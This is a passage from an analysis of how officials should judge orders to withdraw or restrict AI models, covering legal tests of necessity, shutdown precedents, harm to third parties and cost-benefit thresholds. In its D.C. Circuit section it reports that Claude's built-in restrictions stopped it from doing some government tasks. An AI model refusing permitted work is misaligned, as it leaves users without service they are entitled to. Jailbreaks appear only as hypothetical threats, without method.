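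Aharon Barak, a former President of the Supreme Court of Israel, accepts this result in *Proportionality* (2012). In his view, a milder alternative does not make the chosen measure unnecessary if it serves the purpose less well or costs the state more. He considers the milder alternative again at the balancing stage, where the court asks whether the extra benefit of the harsher measure justifies its extra harm.

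His court had reasoned this way in *Beit Sourik* (2004), a case about the route of Israel's separation barrier near Jerusalem. Retired officers proposed a different route that would cut fewer Palestinian farmers off from their land. The court accepted the military commander's view that this alternative gave less security, so his route passed the necessity test. The court then rejected most of his route at the balancing stage, because the small gain in security did not justify the much greater harm to the farmers.

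The German legal theorist Robert Alexy reaches a similar position by a more abstract argument. In *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (published in English in 2002), he bases necessity on Pareto optimality, the economic idea that a situation is wasteful if one side could gain without another losing. On this view, a measure is unnecessary if a milder one would achieve its aim equally well. If the milder measure would achieve the aim less well, choosing between them requires balancing the loss to the aim against the benefit to the people burdened.

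David Bilchitz, a South African constitutional scholar, objects in *Necessity and Proportionality* (2014) that the necessity test would rule out almost nothing under the strict version. Under the opposite reading, any milder measure defeats the government's choice, so courts would strike down nearly everything. He suggests a middle course, in which a court considers the alternatives that achieve the aim in a real and substantial way and compares both their effectiveness and their effect on rights. The Canadian courts' wording is close to this, and so is Lord Reed's test in *Bank Mellat*, which is whether a less intrusive measure would "unacceptably" compromise the objective.

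Barak and Alexy could reply that Bilchitz has moved part of the balancing into the necessity stage under another name. Deciding how much loss of protection is acceptable is a value judgement, and the strict version at least requires judges to make it openly. This is a fair criticism, but the strict version is safe only where a serious balancing stage follows. Canadian courts almost never reject a measure at that stage, and American law mostly has no such stage. Under a statute that requires only a check for less intrusive measures, a mild alternative that an official excludes for being slightly weaker may never be considered further. Bilchitz's version is therefore better for AI orders in legal systems without a serious balancing stage.

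Whether a measure is necessary also depends on how the official has defined the aim. If the aim is that no criminal shall ever get attack code from this model, only withdrawing the model will achieve it. It seems more sensible to base the aim on the capability gain and try to leave criminals no better off than they would be without the model. An imperfect filter may fully achieve that aim if getting past it takes more skill than writing the code. An official who finds that only the harshest measure will achieve the aim should check whether the aim amounts to zero risk.

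Whichever version applies, the official should write down the best alternative that failed and how much less protection it would have provided. The reviewer needs that record for the balancing, where it may be possible to compare the two measures numerically.

### The deepwater-drilling moratorium

The 2010 US halt on deepwater drilling shows what can happen when an authority does not explain why it rejected narrower measures. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April, killing eleven workers. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells.

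In principle, the department could have taken a narrower measure. Its safety report recommended that independent experts recertify blowout preventers, the heavy valves that seal a well in an emergency, and the department could have halted only the rigs whose preventers failed. Eight of the outside experts who worked on the report said publicly that they did not support a blanket moratorium. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June because the department had not justified stopping every rig.

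The department had a better argument than the one it had given. Nobody yet knew why the blowout preventer had failed, and the well was still leaking. Most of the region's ships and crews for fighting oil spills were already working on it, so few people would have been free to respond to a second blowout. Inspecting rigs one by one could not have solved that problem. On 12 July Salazar issued a new suspension with a much fuller explanation, which included the shortage of spill-response equipment. The new suspension defined the affected rigs by equipment type instead of water depth, but it stopped much the same drilling.

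The judge had required better reasons, which the department could give without narrowing the measure. If a company challenges an AI order and a court rules that the authority failed to consider alternatives, the authority may only have to reissue the same order with fuller reasons.

The economic harm also outlasted the halt. Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October 2010, but the department did not approve a deepwater well of the kind it had stopped until 28 February 2011. By then several rigs had left the Gulf for work elsewhere. A federal report of September 2010 estimated that the moratorium would temporarily reduce Gulf Coast employment by up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. An official comparing a full halt with a narrower measure should count the time needed to restart, which may add months to a halt that looks short.

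### The blocking of Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. It often complied, and some of the people were children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. The blocks also cut off Grok's text functions, although the complaint was about images.

Disabling image editing would have dealt with the same danger and left the rest of Grok running, so on its face the block fails the necessity test. But only xAI could turn off a single function. The governments could order internet companies to block the whole service.

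The Malaysian regulator tried milder steps first. It sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, and judged the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but still let any subscriber make them. By 11 January the regulator could reasonably say that the milder measure existed in theory but that xAI was not going to apply it. A short final deadline, with the block as the stated consequence, would have strengthened that case.

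On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia and Indonesia then needed a new reason to keep blocking Grok. For a while they had one, because the announcement didn't show that the new limits worked, and Reuters journalists later found that Grok still sometimes sexualised photographs despite them. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia did so, with conditions, on 1 February.

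Users could also get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and could still reach Grok through X. To be equally effective, an alternative has to match what the harsher measure achieves in practice. A limit that xAI applied on its own servers would have worked wherever users connected from, so it might have protected people better than the block did.

### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

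American courts recently had to interpret a law with a necessity test. The litigation arose from a dispute over contract terms, and nobody had found a new danger in the model. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

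One of them, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems, but only after determining in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why it rejected them.

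The Northern District of California (2026) provisionally blocked the designation on 26 March, and Judge Rita Lin set it aside on 27 August. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin concluded that the Secretary had stated the required finding about less intrusive measures without actually making it. The department had repeated the statutory phrase in several documents, but she found that nothing in the record discussed any such measure, including the four-page memorandum that justified the designation and six identical letters to Congress.

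The department could have taken the obvious alternative of using its ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The department replied that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin answered that the memorandum had never raised that concern and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover subcontractors too. Lawfare also suggested that the department could tell the main contractors on specific contracts not to use Anthropic.

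Lin also ruled on grounds other than necessity, holding that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that it had denied Anthropic a fair hearing. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

The second statute, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires the same finding about less intrusive measures. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court upheld Anthropic's exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found ample support for the view that Claude posed a risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model and these had stopped it from performing some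 tasks for government users.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says the court accepted that the Secretary had wanted "a clean break". A milder alternative, examining each contractor's use of Claude, would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. The court also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252, which refers to an "adversary" where the 2018 law refers to "any person".

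The two rulings are therefore compatible on what counts as a risk, but harder to reconcile on necessity, where the statutes use the same words. Lin looked for evidence that somebody had considered the alternatives, while the appeals court treated the effort of considering them as a reason against them. The word "reasonably" gives the appeals court some support, and Barak too would disregard an alternative that costs the state more. But examining options always takes time and money, so the requirement protects nobody if that is enough to excuse an official from doing it.

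The urgency was also doubtful. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which would have left time to look at the contracts. Anthropic objected in court that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department could answer that replacing software takes time, even when the software is dangerous.

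Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the definition of a risk, not the alternatives. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that she thought the law targets deceptive, subversive acts. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the majority's reading could make an openly stated licence term count as a security risk.

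Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, an American official who must make a finding about less intrusive measures should follow Lin's stricter approach. Writing a page on the measures the department considered and why they would not work takes little effort and would satisfy either court.

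### Writing an order that the recipient can obey narrowly

An official who chooses a narrow measure may still cause a broad one by wording the order badly, as happened with the nationality condition in June 2026.

The official first has to choose what the order should restrict. Rozenshtein points out that an export control on an AI model could cover its weights, the dangerous content it produces, or all access to it. For a hosted model, a control on the weights would hardly affect ordinary users, but it could shut out the developer's own foreign researchers, including people needed to repair the fault. A control on dangerous content best fits a concern about cyberattacks, but it works only if the provider's filters work. A ban on all foreign access needs no filter, but the provider has to know which users are foreign.

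Some orders restrict more than their aim requires. When Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, he also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

Before signing, the official can test a draft against a few questions:

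- Can the recipient distinguish the users, requests or functions that the order covers from all the others, with the systems it has today?
- Can it do so before the deadline?
- If it can't, what will it switch off to be safe, and who depends on that?
- Do the penalties give it a reason to stop more than the order requires?
- Could different wording achieve the same aim without requiring the distinction?

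The quickest way to answer these questions is to call the provider's engineers, read them the draft, and ask what they would do if they received it. If secrecy rules out the call, technical staff in another agency can make a rougher guess.

In the hospital case, an order to "deny the model to anyone who may attack a hospital" would fail the first question, because the provider cannot know what its customers intend. A better order would give the provider until midnight to stop the model from writing working attack code for the named product, and let the provider choose the method. The provider might choose a weak filter, so the order should also name the tester who will try to get past it. It should also require the provider to call the authority before withdrawing more than the order requires, so that the authority can extend the deadline or change the wording while the model is still running.

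## What past shutdowns cost the people who depended on the system

Even a carefully worded order usually harms people who had nothing to do with the danger. An official has to estimate this harm before weighing it against the benefit of acting. Past shutdowns give some idea of how large it can be, but most did not involve AI, so the official also has to judge how well each result would apply to withdrawing an AI model.

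### Lost work

The closest precedent is Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority blocked on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Access returned about four weeks later. The ban came suddenly and covered only one country, so economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers in similar countries who still had access. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it logs the time of every public change.

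Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France to study Italy's ChatGPT ban. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. The figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a normal day such a user had a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The total activity of these users did not change measurably, and the researchers found no effect among users without an affiliation.

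Italians also looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks jumped on the first working day and fell back over the next three. Over the week, about 9 per cent more Italians than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days on each side of the ban. This time they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems in their software. The margin of error includes a fall of about 4 per cent in the chance that a user produced anything on a given day, but not a fall of half.

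The overall result combined different effects on less and more experienced users. People with newer accounts, whom the economists treated as less experienced, were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 gave beginners faulty code whose errors the beginners could not recognise, but acknowledge that it may just have distracted them. Experienced users did no better without it and resolved fewer reported problems.

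Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a much longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Among 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal, they found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed each other's code more. Unlike Kreitmeir and Raschky, they found that beginners lost the most productivity.

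The 50 per cent figure should therefore not be used, although a company fighting an order may want to quote it. For a suspension of several weeks, 6.4 per cent is the best available estimate. It measures activity, such as the number of changes submitted, not the value of the work. It is still unclear whether beginners lose more than experts. The age of an account is a rough guide to experience, since a veteran programmer can open a new one.

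The Italian results apply only to a limited extent to a withdrawal today. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and few firms had built it into their products. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology, and two other chatbots. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which would not work if the provider withdrew a model everywhere. Fully withdrawing a model that now runs inside thousands of companies' software could do more damage, unless those companies can quickly switch to a rival. An official who expects people to get around a measure should lower their estimates of both the harm it does and the protection it provides.

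### Hospitals and other essential services

Withdrawing a model could injure people if hospitals, emergency services or utilities rely on it. The best-documented case of many hospitals losing one supplier's software at once was an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Staff had to repair each machine by hand.

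*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The researchers had a baseline because they were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. They counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of addresses that responded differed sharply from the previous two weeks, or if its connection for exchanging patient records stopped responding. The record connections failed 128 times on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six times a day beforehand.

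Four researchers then sorted the 1,098 affected services by function. They judged that 239, or 22 per cent, were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans. Another 15 per cent kept hospitals running, for example by scheduling staff. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most of the hospital outages they could time using the address scans ended within six hours, but 8 per cent lasted more than two days.

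CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". According to Becker's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, the company complained that nobody had checked whether the hospitals ran its software, or allowed for an unrelated failure of Microsoft's cloud service at about the same time. The jump on 19 July is too large to be normal variation, but the objection is fair about how much of the damage CrowdStrike caused. The study also did not measure whether any patient was harmed, which is the most important question.

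Studies of cyberattacks on hospitals have reached conflicting conclusions about whether patients die when computer systems go down. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers across England's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found that infected hospitals treated significantly fewer patients and that five had to divert emergencies elsewhere, but reported no rise in deaths. It also calls mortality a crude measure of harm, since a delayed diagnosis may harm a patient months later. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), a study of ransomware attacks on American hospitals, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients in the federal Medicare programme from 2016 to 2021, mostly because patients who were already in hospital when an attack began became more likely to die.

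All of these events took down whole computer systems without warning. Withdrawing an AI model stops only the functions that use it and leaves the hospital's computers, records and monitors working. The provider of a hosted model can also restore it centrally, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to visit each machine. The numbers therefore show how much hospitals depend on shared software, but they can't be used to predict the effects of an order against an AI model. When one supplier fails everywhere, neighbouring hospitals may also be affected and unable to take each other's patients. The provider's total number of hospital customers is a poor measure of the danger, because most of the services that failed in 2024 had no clear connection with care. The official needs to know which functions would stop and how long the staff could manage without them.

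### A company cut off by its supplier

An intervention may also affect a single organisation that relies on a provider for its daily work. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, including email. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it could not access its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

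Nayara moved its internal messages to the Indian web company Rediff, but the new service could not recover emails and files stored with Microsoft, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*. Microsoft restored everything on 30 July, just before the court was due to hear the case.

It is hard to tell how much damage the suspension did. When Nayara sued, it spoke of an "abrupt and unilateral suspension of critical services". After Microsoft restored the services, Nayara announced that there had been "no disruption to business continuity", according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Neither statement is good evidence, because a company has reason to stress its losses in court and to play them down to customers and lenders. Nayara did cut production at its refinery, which can process 400,000 barrels a day, but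 Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. Blaming the whole cutback on the lost software would therefore overstate the harm considerably.

The case applies well to AI in one respect, because a customer that loses a model may also lose what it has stored with the provider, such as past conversations, uploaded documents and versions of the model adapted to its own work. Switching to another provider does not restore these. An authority can often avoid this harm by letting customers download their data while the model stays off.

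A short interruption can also change what customers do for years. In May 2025, news agencies reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but by that autumn the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. When a customer switches like this, the provider loses a customer, and nobody has measured whether the switch weakens or strengthens the customer's security.

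### Cutting off communication

Governments have far more experience shutting down the internet than AI. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counts at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most the digital-rights group and its partners have ever recorded. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* reports that 75 of them continued into 2026.

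Estimates of the economic cost of internet shutdowns vary widely. In 2016 Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, put the cost of 81 shutdowns over one year at $2.4 billion or more. In early 2026 the Internet Society's online tracker, *Internet Shutdowns*, showed a loss of about $83 million in combined GDP over twelve months. It had recorded 96 shutdowns since January 2025.

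Part of the gap may be real, because a week offline costs a large economy more than a small one, but much also depends on method. West multiplied the length of a shutdown by the part of the economy that runs on the internet. That treats every online sale as lost, even if the customer pays in cash or buys the same thing a week later. Multiplying an AI provider's daily revenue, or its customers' revenue, by the length of a withdrawal would repeat this error. Counts of shutdowns also differ. The Internet Society had found them in only 14 countries, and Access Now in 52.

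Governments often justify shutdowns as a way to stop rumours and prevent violence, but the little research on this suggests they may fail. Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) compares protests in India in 2016 with and without a shutdown. Violence tended to grow during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak argues that peaceful protest needs more coordination than rioting, so people who cannot communicate turn to violence. Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) describes something similar in Egypt, where protests in Cairo spread to many more places after the government cut internet and mobile connections on 28 January 2011.

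The main objection to such studies is that authorities cut the internet when they expect trouble, so violence might have grown anyway. Rydzak's comparison cannot fully rule this out. Still, a government that claims a shutdown saved lives has no better evidence. The courts that have limited internet shutdowns also did not need proof that shutdowns cause violence.

Losing one AI model is much less serious than losing the internet, because people can still make phone calls, read the news and use other models. The losses are more similar if a government blocks all leading models at once, or if people rely on a chatbot for information they cannot easily get elsewhere, such as medical advice in their own language. In a public emergency, some of them will turn to worse sources.

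### People attached to a particular model

Some users lose something they cannot replace. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested that they had lost a companion or a trusted working partner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but at ChatGPT's size that is hundreds of thousands of people.

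In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest over the removal of GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their work, and others had formed an emotional bond with it. Much of their anger was about having no choice, which suggests that notice and a transition period might have prevented some of the distress.

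Earlier changes to companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, produced similar reactions. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from its chatbot. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found more negative emotion and more talk of mental health in users' Reddit posts afterwards. Users who felt their companion had become somebody else were more likely to mourn it. In further surveys and experiments, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The model had stayed online, so disabling one function, normally a mild measure, can hurt some people badly.

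Jaime Banks surveyed several dozen users of another companion app, Soulmate, as it was about to close in September 2023. Her *Deletion, departure, death* (2024) describes reactions ranging from indifference to the kind of grief people feel after a death. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service.

None of these studies shows how common serious distress is. People who post on a forum or answer a survey about losing a companion are likely to be the most attached, and nobody followed a representative group of users to see whether they became ill, recovered or found other company. Attachment is also not always good for the user. By the time of the second withdrawal, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged a relative's suicide. Withdrawing a model like this may protect some vulnerable users while putting others at risk. An authority that orders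 a withdrawal should at least require the provider to tell users what is happening, save their conversations and direct people in crisis to human help.

### Deaths caused by precaution

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan closed its other reactors one by one as a precaution, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more coal, gas and oil instead, and electricity became more expensive.

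In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that electricity prices rose more in Japanese regions that had used more nuclear power, with the increase reaching 38 per cent in the Tokyo region by the end of 2014. Households used less electricity as prices rose, especially in winter. In months of extreme cold, deaths rose more where electricity had become more expensive. The economists estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population, or more than 4,500 for the whole country. They compared this with a projected 130 deaths from the Fukushima accident's radiation.

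An earlier version, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), stated in its abstract that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. But the benefit of closing the other reactors was a lower risk of another accident, so the deaths from the first one don't measure how many lives the shutdown saved. If the chance of another accident during those years was 5 per cent, the shutdown would have had to prevent one that killed 90,000 people to make up for 4,500 deaths. That is far more than 130, so the economists may well be right that the shutdown led to more deaths than it prevented. But showing this requires an estimate of future accidents, which they did not make.

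Researchers disagree about how many people died and why. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimate that higher prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. The government had also urged people to save power, and households in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas raised their average air-conditioner setting from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. By comparing regions with different savings targets, He and Tanaka attribute about 7,710 premature deaths a year to the energy-saving campaigns, mainly in hot weather. Neidell and colleagues found hardly any effect in summer, perhaps because they looked only at prices.

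*Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017) had found the opposite for heat. In the 15 prefectures that cut electricity use most, heat-related deaths fell by 5 to 9 per cent after the earthquake. The data end in 2012, and people who had heard many warnings about the hot summer may have protected themselves in other ways. Because the findings conflict, 7,710 is not a safe figure to quote. The evidence on cold is less contested here, but it comes from one research team.

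Whether to blame the deaths on an emergency measure is also debatable. The first closures were urgent, but the reactors then had to pass inspections and meet new safety standards. According to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*, 28 were still closed in February 2018. A shorter halt, or help with old people's heating bills, might have prevented many of the deaths without restarting any unsafe reactors.

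The Japanese numbers cannot be transferred to AI models, which do not provide heat in winter and usually have closer substitutes than a third of a country's electricity does. The way the harm spread does carry over. The people who died had no direct connection with a nuclear plant, their deaths looked like ordinary winter deaths, and economists took years to find them. If an AI model helps a health service decide whom to call in for cancer screening, withdrawing it might kill people whom nobody would think of as its users.

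### A checklist for third-party harm

An official can gather the most important facts by asking six questions of the provider and a few of its large customers. The last column gives the answers for the hospital case, with invented figures for a full withdrawal.

| Question | What to find out | The hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| How many people use it? | Direct users, and users of products built on the model | 3 million people, including 200,000 programmers |
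| Which uses are essential? | Where someone could be injured or lose vital help, and how long staff could manage without the model | 30 hospitals use it to pick out urgent scans and could do this by hand for two days |
| What are the substitutes? | What else could do the job, how long switching takes, and what data users would lose | Programmers can switch the same day; hospitals need three weeks to approve another tool |
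| How much notice can users have? | The longest warning that would not help an attacker | Six hours |
| How long will it last? | The planned period, a likely extension, and the time to restart | Ten days until the software is fixed, and one day to restart |
| Will trust return? | Which users would leave for good or stop using such tools | Four hospitals say they would not come back |

The official can use some of the answers to make a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose the eleven days include eight working days and programmers lose 6.4 per cent of their output, as Bonabi and colleagues found in Italy. The loss is then 200,000 × 8 × 0.064, or about 102,000 working days, worth about €31 million at €300 a day. This figure already allows for programmers switching to another model, since Italian programmers could do that too, so the official should not reduce it again for that reason. Because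 the studies' estimates differ so much, a range from almost nothing to perhaps three times this amount would be more honest than a single figure.

The answer about scans matters more, although it is harder to value in money. The hospitals can manage for two days and the withdrawal will last eleven, so for nine days some patients with a stroke or a bleed may wait too long. This kind of harm may be close to zero at first and then rise steeply when staff are exhausted or a backlog forms, whereas lost programming work may shrink as people find other tools. An official who finds the point where harm starts to rise steeply can shorten the measure, keep the model running for those 30 hospitals, or send them extra staff before the two days are over.

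When adding up the losses, it is easy to count the same loss twice, for instance as a software company's lost sales and again as the amount its customers did not spend. It is also easy to count the provider's own losses as third-party harm. The official should list the provider's losses separately, because if the provider was careless, its losses may deserve less weight than those of a hospital that did nothing wrong.

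The losses that are easiest to document are not necessarily the largest. A company can quickly produce a figure for lost revenue. Researchers have much less to say about:

- injuries and deaths, since the main study of the CrowdStrike failure did not look for them and the studies of hospital cyberattacks disagree;
- distress among people attached to a model, for which there are vivid reports but no reliable rate;
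- harm to people who never knew that a service they relied on used AI;
- attacks that defenders fail to stop because they have lost a tool;
- the effect on trust, which may take years to appear.

These gaps mostly make third-party harm look smaller than it is, while companies' own estimates tend to make it look larger. An official cannot correct precisely for either in a few hours, but can order the provider to keep anonymised records of who lost access, for how long and what they used instead, and can ask a few hospitals to record every delayed scan. This takes little effort and would give the next official who considers withdrawing a model figures from an actual withdrawal.

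## Balancing: weighing the danger against the harm of acting

Users of a withdrawn model almost certainly lose something, while the attack the authority fears may never happen. To compare the two harms, an official has to weight the harm from the attack by its probability and count only the part that the measure would prevent.

### Comparing a possible harm with a certain cost

A first comparison needs four quantities:

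- *p*, the probability that the harm happens if nobody acts
- *H*, the size of that harm
- *r*, the share of the danger that the measure removes, from 0 to 1
- *C*, the third-party harm that the measure does

On average, the measure prevents p × r × H of harm. The official should consider it only if p × r × H is greater than C. If several measures meet this condition, the best is the one for which p × r × H exceeds C by the most. All the figures must cover the same period, and H and C must be in the same unit. C leaves out the provider's own losses, which the official can add if the provider did nothing to cause the danger.

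Suppose a jailbreak of a hosted model may help criminals attack the payment systems of several banks, and the banks need ten days to install a fix. A successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. Withdrawing the model entirely for those ten days would cost users $150 million and remove only 60 per cent of the danger, because some criminals would manage with other tools. A targeted filter would cost users $10 million and remove 50 per cent of the danger. All these figures are invented.

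Full withdrawal prevents an expected loss of p × 0.6 × $10 billion, which exceeds its $150 million cost once p is above 2.5 per cent. The filter is better than doing nothing once p is above 0.2 per cent. The choice between them depends only on their differences. Withdrawal removes an extra tenth of the danger, worth p × $1 billion, and costs an extra $140 million, so it is better than the filter only if p is above 14 per cent.

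| Probability of the attack | Net benefit of full withdrawal | Net benefit of the filter | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$144 million | −$5 million | Do nothing |
| 1% | −$90 million | $40 million | Filter |
| 5% | $150 million | $240 million | Filter |
| 14% | $690 million | $690 million | Equal |
| 20% | $1,050 million | $990 million | Full withdrawal |

An official is most likely to go wrong between 2.5 and 14 per cent. At 5 per cent, withdrawal does $150 million more good than harm compared with doing nothing, but the filter would do $90 million better still. An official who compares withdrawal only with doing nothing will miss this. Arguments in an emergency easily narrow to those two options, with the authority insisting that it cannot do nothing and the provider insisting that the danger is small.

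Balancing also lets us reconsider a filter that the strict necessity test excluded for being slightly less effective than withdrawal. Balancing weighs the extra protection from withdrawal against the extra harm withdrawal causes, and unless an attack is fairly likely, the extra protection does not justify that harm.

The size of the possible loss matters as well as the average. A 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion and a certain loss of $100 million have the same expected value, but people buy insurance, paying a little more than their expected loss to avoid the risk of a ruinous one. A government can reasonably do the same, within limits, by giving H some extra weight, and it should state how much.

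### How duration and substitutes change the answer

Assume that withdrawal costs $15 million a day, the filter costs $1 million a day, and an attack is equally likely on each of the ten days. If the provider needs a day to build the filter, the official can only withdraw the model or do nothing on the first day, so a probability of attack above 2.5 per cent justifies withdrawal. From the second day the filter is available, and the threshold for withdrawal rises to 14 per cent. If the probability is 5 per cent, the official should have the model withdrawn tonight and restored tomorrow with the filter in place.

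A measure is less proportionate if it outlasts the danger. If the banks install the fix after ten days but the authority keeps its measure in force for twenty, the harm doubles without any added protection. The harm may also grow faster than the number of days, as with the hospitals that can pick out urgent scans by hand for only two days.

A good rival model lets users carry on working, which reduces C, but it may also let criminals carry on, which reduces r. The table assumes that a rival model reduces withdrawal's cost to users from $150 million to $50 million. In the last row, criminals can use the rival too, so both withdrawal and the filter remove only a fifth as much of the danger as before.

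| Situation | Withdrawal beats doing nothing above | Withdrawal beats the filter above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5% | 14% |
| Measure lasts twenty days, danger lasts ten | 5% | 28% |
| Rival model helps users, but its safeguards stop criminals | 0.8% | 4% |
| Rival model helps users and criminals alike | 4.2% | 20% |

A provider's competitors may tell the authority that customers can easily switch to them. That is a good argument for withdrawal only if criminals cannot switch too. The official should also count criminals' substitutes only once. In this example the substitutes reduce r, so H has to be the full damage of an attack, not just the part that depends on this model.

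### Posner's rule for injunctions

American judges make a similar comparison when someone asks for a preliminary injunction. In 1985 Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, dropped its US distributor, American Hospital Supply. The distributor sued and obtained an injunction that kept the contract in force until trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld the injunction for the federal appeals court in Chicago. A judge who must act on an incomplete record, he reasoned, should choose whichever course minimises the cost of being mistaken, and should therefore grant an injunction only if

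P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

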